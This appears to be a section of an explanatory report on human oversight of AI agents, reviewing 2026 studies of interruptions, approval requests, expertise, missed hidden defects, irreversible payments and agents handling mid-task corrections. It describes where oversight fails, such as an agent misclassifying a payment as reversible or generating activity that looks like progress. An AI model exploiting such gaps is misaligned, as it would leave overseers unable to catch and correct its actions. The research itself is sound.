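Reviewing plans may also prevent some faults. In a study with 48 participants, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising web agents. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once such an action was visible, those strategies did not improve people's success at correcting it as much.

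### Do experienced users watch more closely?

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could be because experienced users' turns are longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a novice's message typically set off about 5 actions and an expert's about 12. If new and experienced users' turns have those lengths, new users interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times, which would mean that experienced users supervise slightly less closely.

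The calculation is only an illustration, because that study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with the tool. Anthropic adds in its report on interruptions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions also replace some refusals, because a user who approves each action can object by saying no instead of interrupting. If each turn includes five requests and she refuses 3% of all requests, about 14% of her turns will contain a refusal. Someone who moves from approving actions to watching them could therefore interrupt more often and still object less often overall.

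Independent data show that people make most of their corrections after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the result after 45.7%. Half of the turns lasted no more than about 20 seconds, which left little time to step in. The interruption rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding, because users can interrupt more as they gain experience while new users keep the average stable.

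To tell whether a rise in interruptions comes from greater vigilance or from longer runs, researchers could follow the same people on similar tasks and count interruptions per action and per minute. They would also need to plant faults and measure the share that people catch before any harm follows. Better vigilance would raise that share, but longer runs alone would not. Researchers could also review the turns that nobody interrupted to see what people had let through.

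Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. People with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing these defects. Skill in Python did help. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

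### What expertise does for steering

In the study of 400,000 sessions, people made on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study also suggests that knowing the subject helps. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user seemed to get what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people with at least intermediate expertise in 28–33%.

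In relative terms, the gap was wider in sessions that ran into trouble. Experts turned 15% of these sessions into verified successes, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up in 19% of them, while everyone else gave up in 5–7%. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert.

This fits the claim that people can steer only as well as they can judge, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user or the agent tended to correct the other. Some users may therefore have been rated as more expert because their corrections worked well.

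### A wrong file edit and a sent payment

Stepping in works only if the person sees the fault in time, someone can still undo the action, and the agent accepts the correction. Data & Society (2026) drew up a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and added that people need to know what the system can and can't do.

Suppose the manager's agent writes the meeting into the wrong project's schedule and overwrites another entry, and a colleague notices the next morning. If the software has kept the earlier version, the manager restores it and tells the agent "the other project". The mistake has caused only a little confusion, so she didn't need to watch the edit happen.

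A request for approval might not have helped her anyway. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) looked at 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and attributed 31 of them partly to requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. She could have judged a request such as "replace row 14 of the Hale project schedule".

Suppose the agent pays a deposit for the room and sends £4,500 instead of £450. If she is only watching, she has to spot the extra zero in the moment between the agent filling in the form and submitting it. Afterwards, "that's ten times too much" is still a valid magnitude correction, but the agent can do little except ask for the money back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes asking a person after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

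Approval in advance is clearly better for the payment if she reads the amount, and she is more likely to read it if requests are rare. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would make 8 requests in 1,000 actions. But the estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and an agent that misclassified a payment as reversible would send it without asking.

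Several recent proposals combine the two kinds of supervision in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes giving agents more or less freedom depending on the length and stakes of the task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation for high-impact actions, a way to interrupt the rest, and a preference for drafts and trial runs. Drafts let people correct mistakes before they take effect. If the agent sets the deposit to be paid tomorrow instead of paying it now, the manager can fix the extra zero as easily as the wrong schedule.

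### Seeing the fault in time

Even with unlimited time, people miss faults that show no obvious signs. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each hidden defect passed the tests that participants had to run before submitting their work. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

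An obvious failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These samples are small, and the 11 cases came from six people. But if the effect is real, someone watching a mostly reliable agent will usually be less alert than they would be right after a failure.

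People may not watch an agent while it works. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report that most participants in their first study wanted to leave a web agent running while they did something else. They found it tedious to return to a long record of its actions, and they missed small but important errors. For example, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, when the basket held only two. A redesigned display helped another 12 people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, and they were more confident in the answers whose errors they missed.

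*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) offers some support for closer involvement. It describes an agent that splits its work into steps that people can inspect and change. Participants found errors that a review of the finished spreadsheet would have missed. They also helped make decisions during the work, which takes more effort than approving each step.

People can also discover what they want by watching the agent work. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some specified a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only after they saw the agent going against it. A request to approve the purchase could have prompted the same correction, but people might have found it harder to recognise a choice the agent had made ten steps earlier. Some participants also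 took over before anything had gone wrong, especially to avoid a mistake they couldn't undo.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, raise a longer-term objection to both kinds of supervision. They argue that people who hand over their work lose practice at it and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared when their help is needed. A manager who hasn't booked a room for two years may no longer know what a deposit should cost. The paper draws on research into automation more generally, and long-term evidence on people supervising AI agents is still limited.

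### Will the agent take the correction?

An agent that receives a correction partway through a task has to work out which of its earlier actions still stand. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 165 web tasks by sending simulated messages after 60% of the agent's original run. The messages added, changed or withdrew a requirement. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of six models, completed about 55% of the tasks with an added requirement, and the other five completed between 23% and 44%.

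Newer models probably do better, and some of these failures may have happened more because the tasks were hard than because the agents handled the interruption badly. Most agents that succeeded did so within about ten actions of the message. When agents failed both with and without the new message, most took more actions and wrote more after receiving it, so a person watching could easily have mistaken the extra activity for progress.

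To act on the manager's correction about the schedule, the agent has to stop editing, restore the entry it overwrote, add the meeting to the right schedule and check whether any invitations used the wrong one. If it only adds the meeting, it has followed her words but left the damage in place, and she would have to look at the old schedule again to find out.
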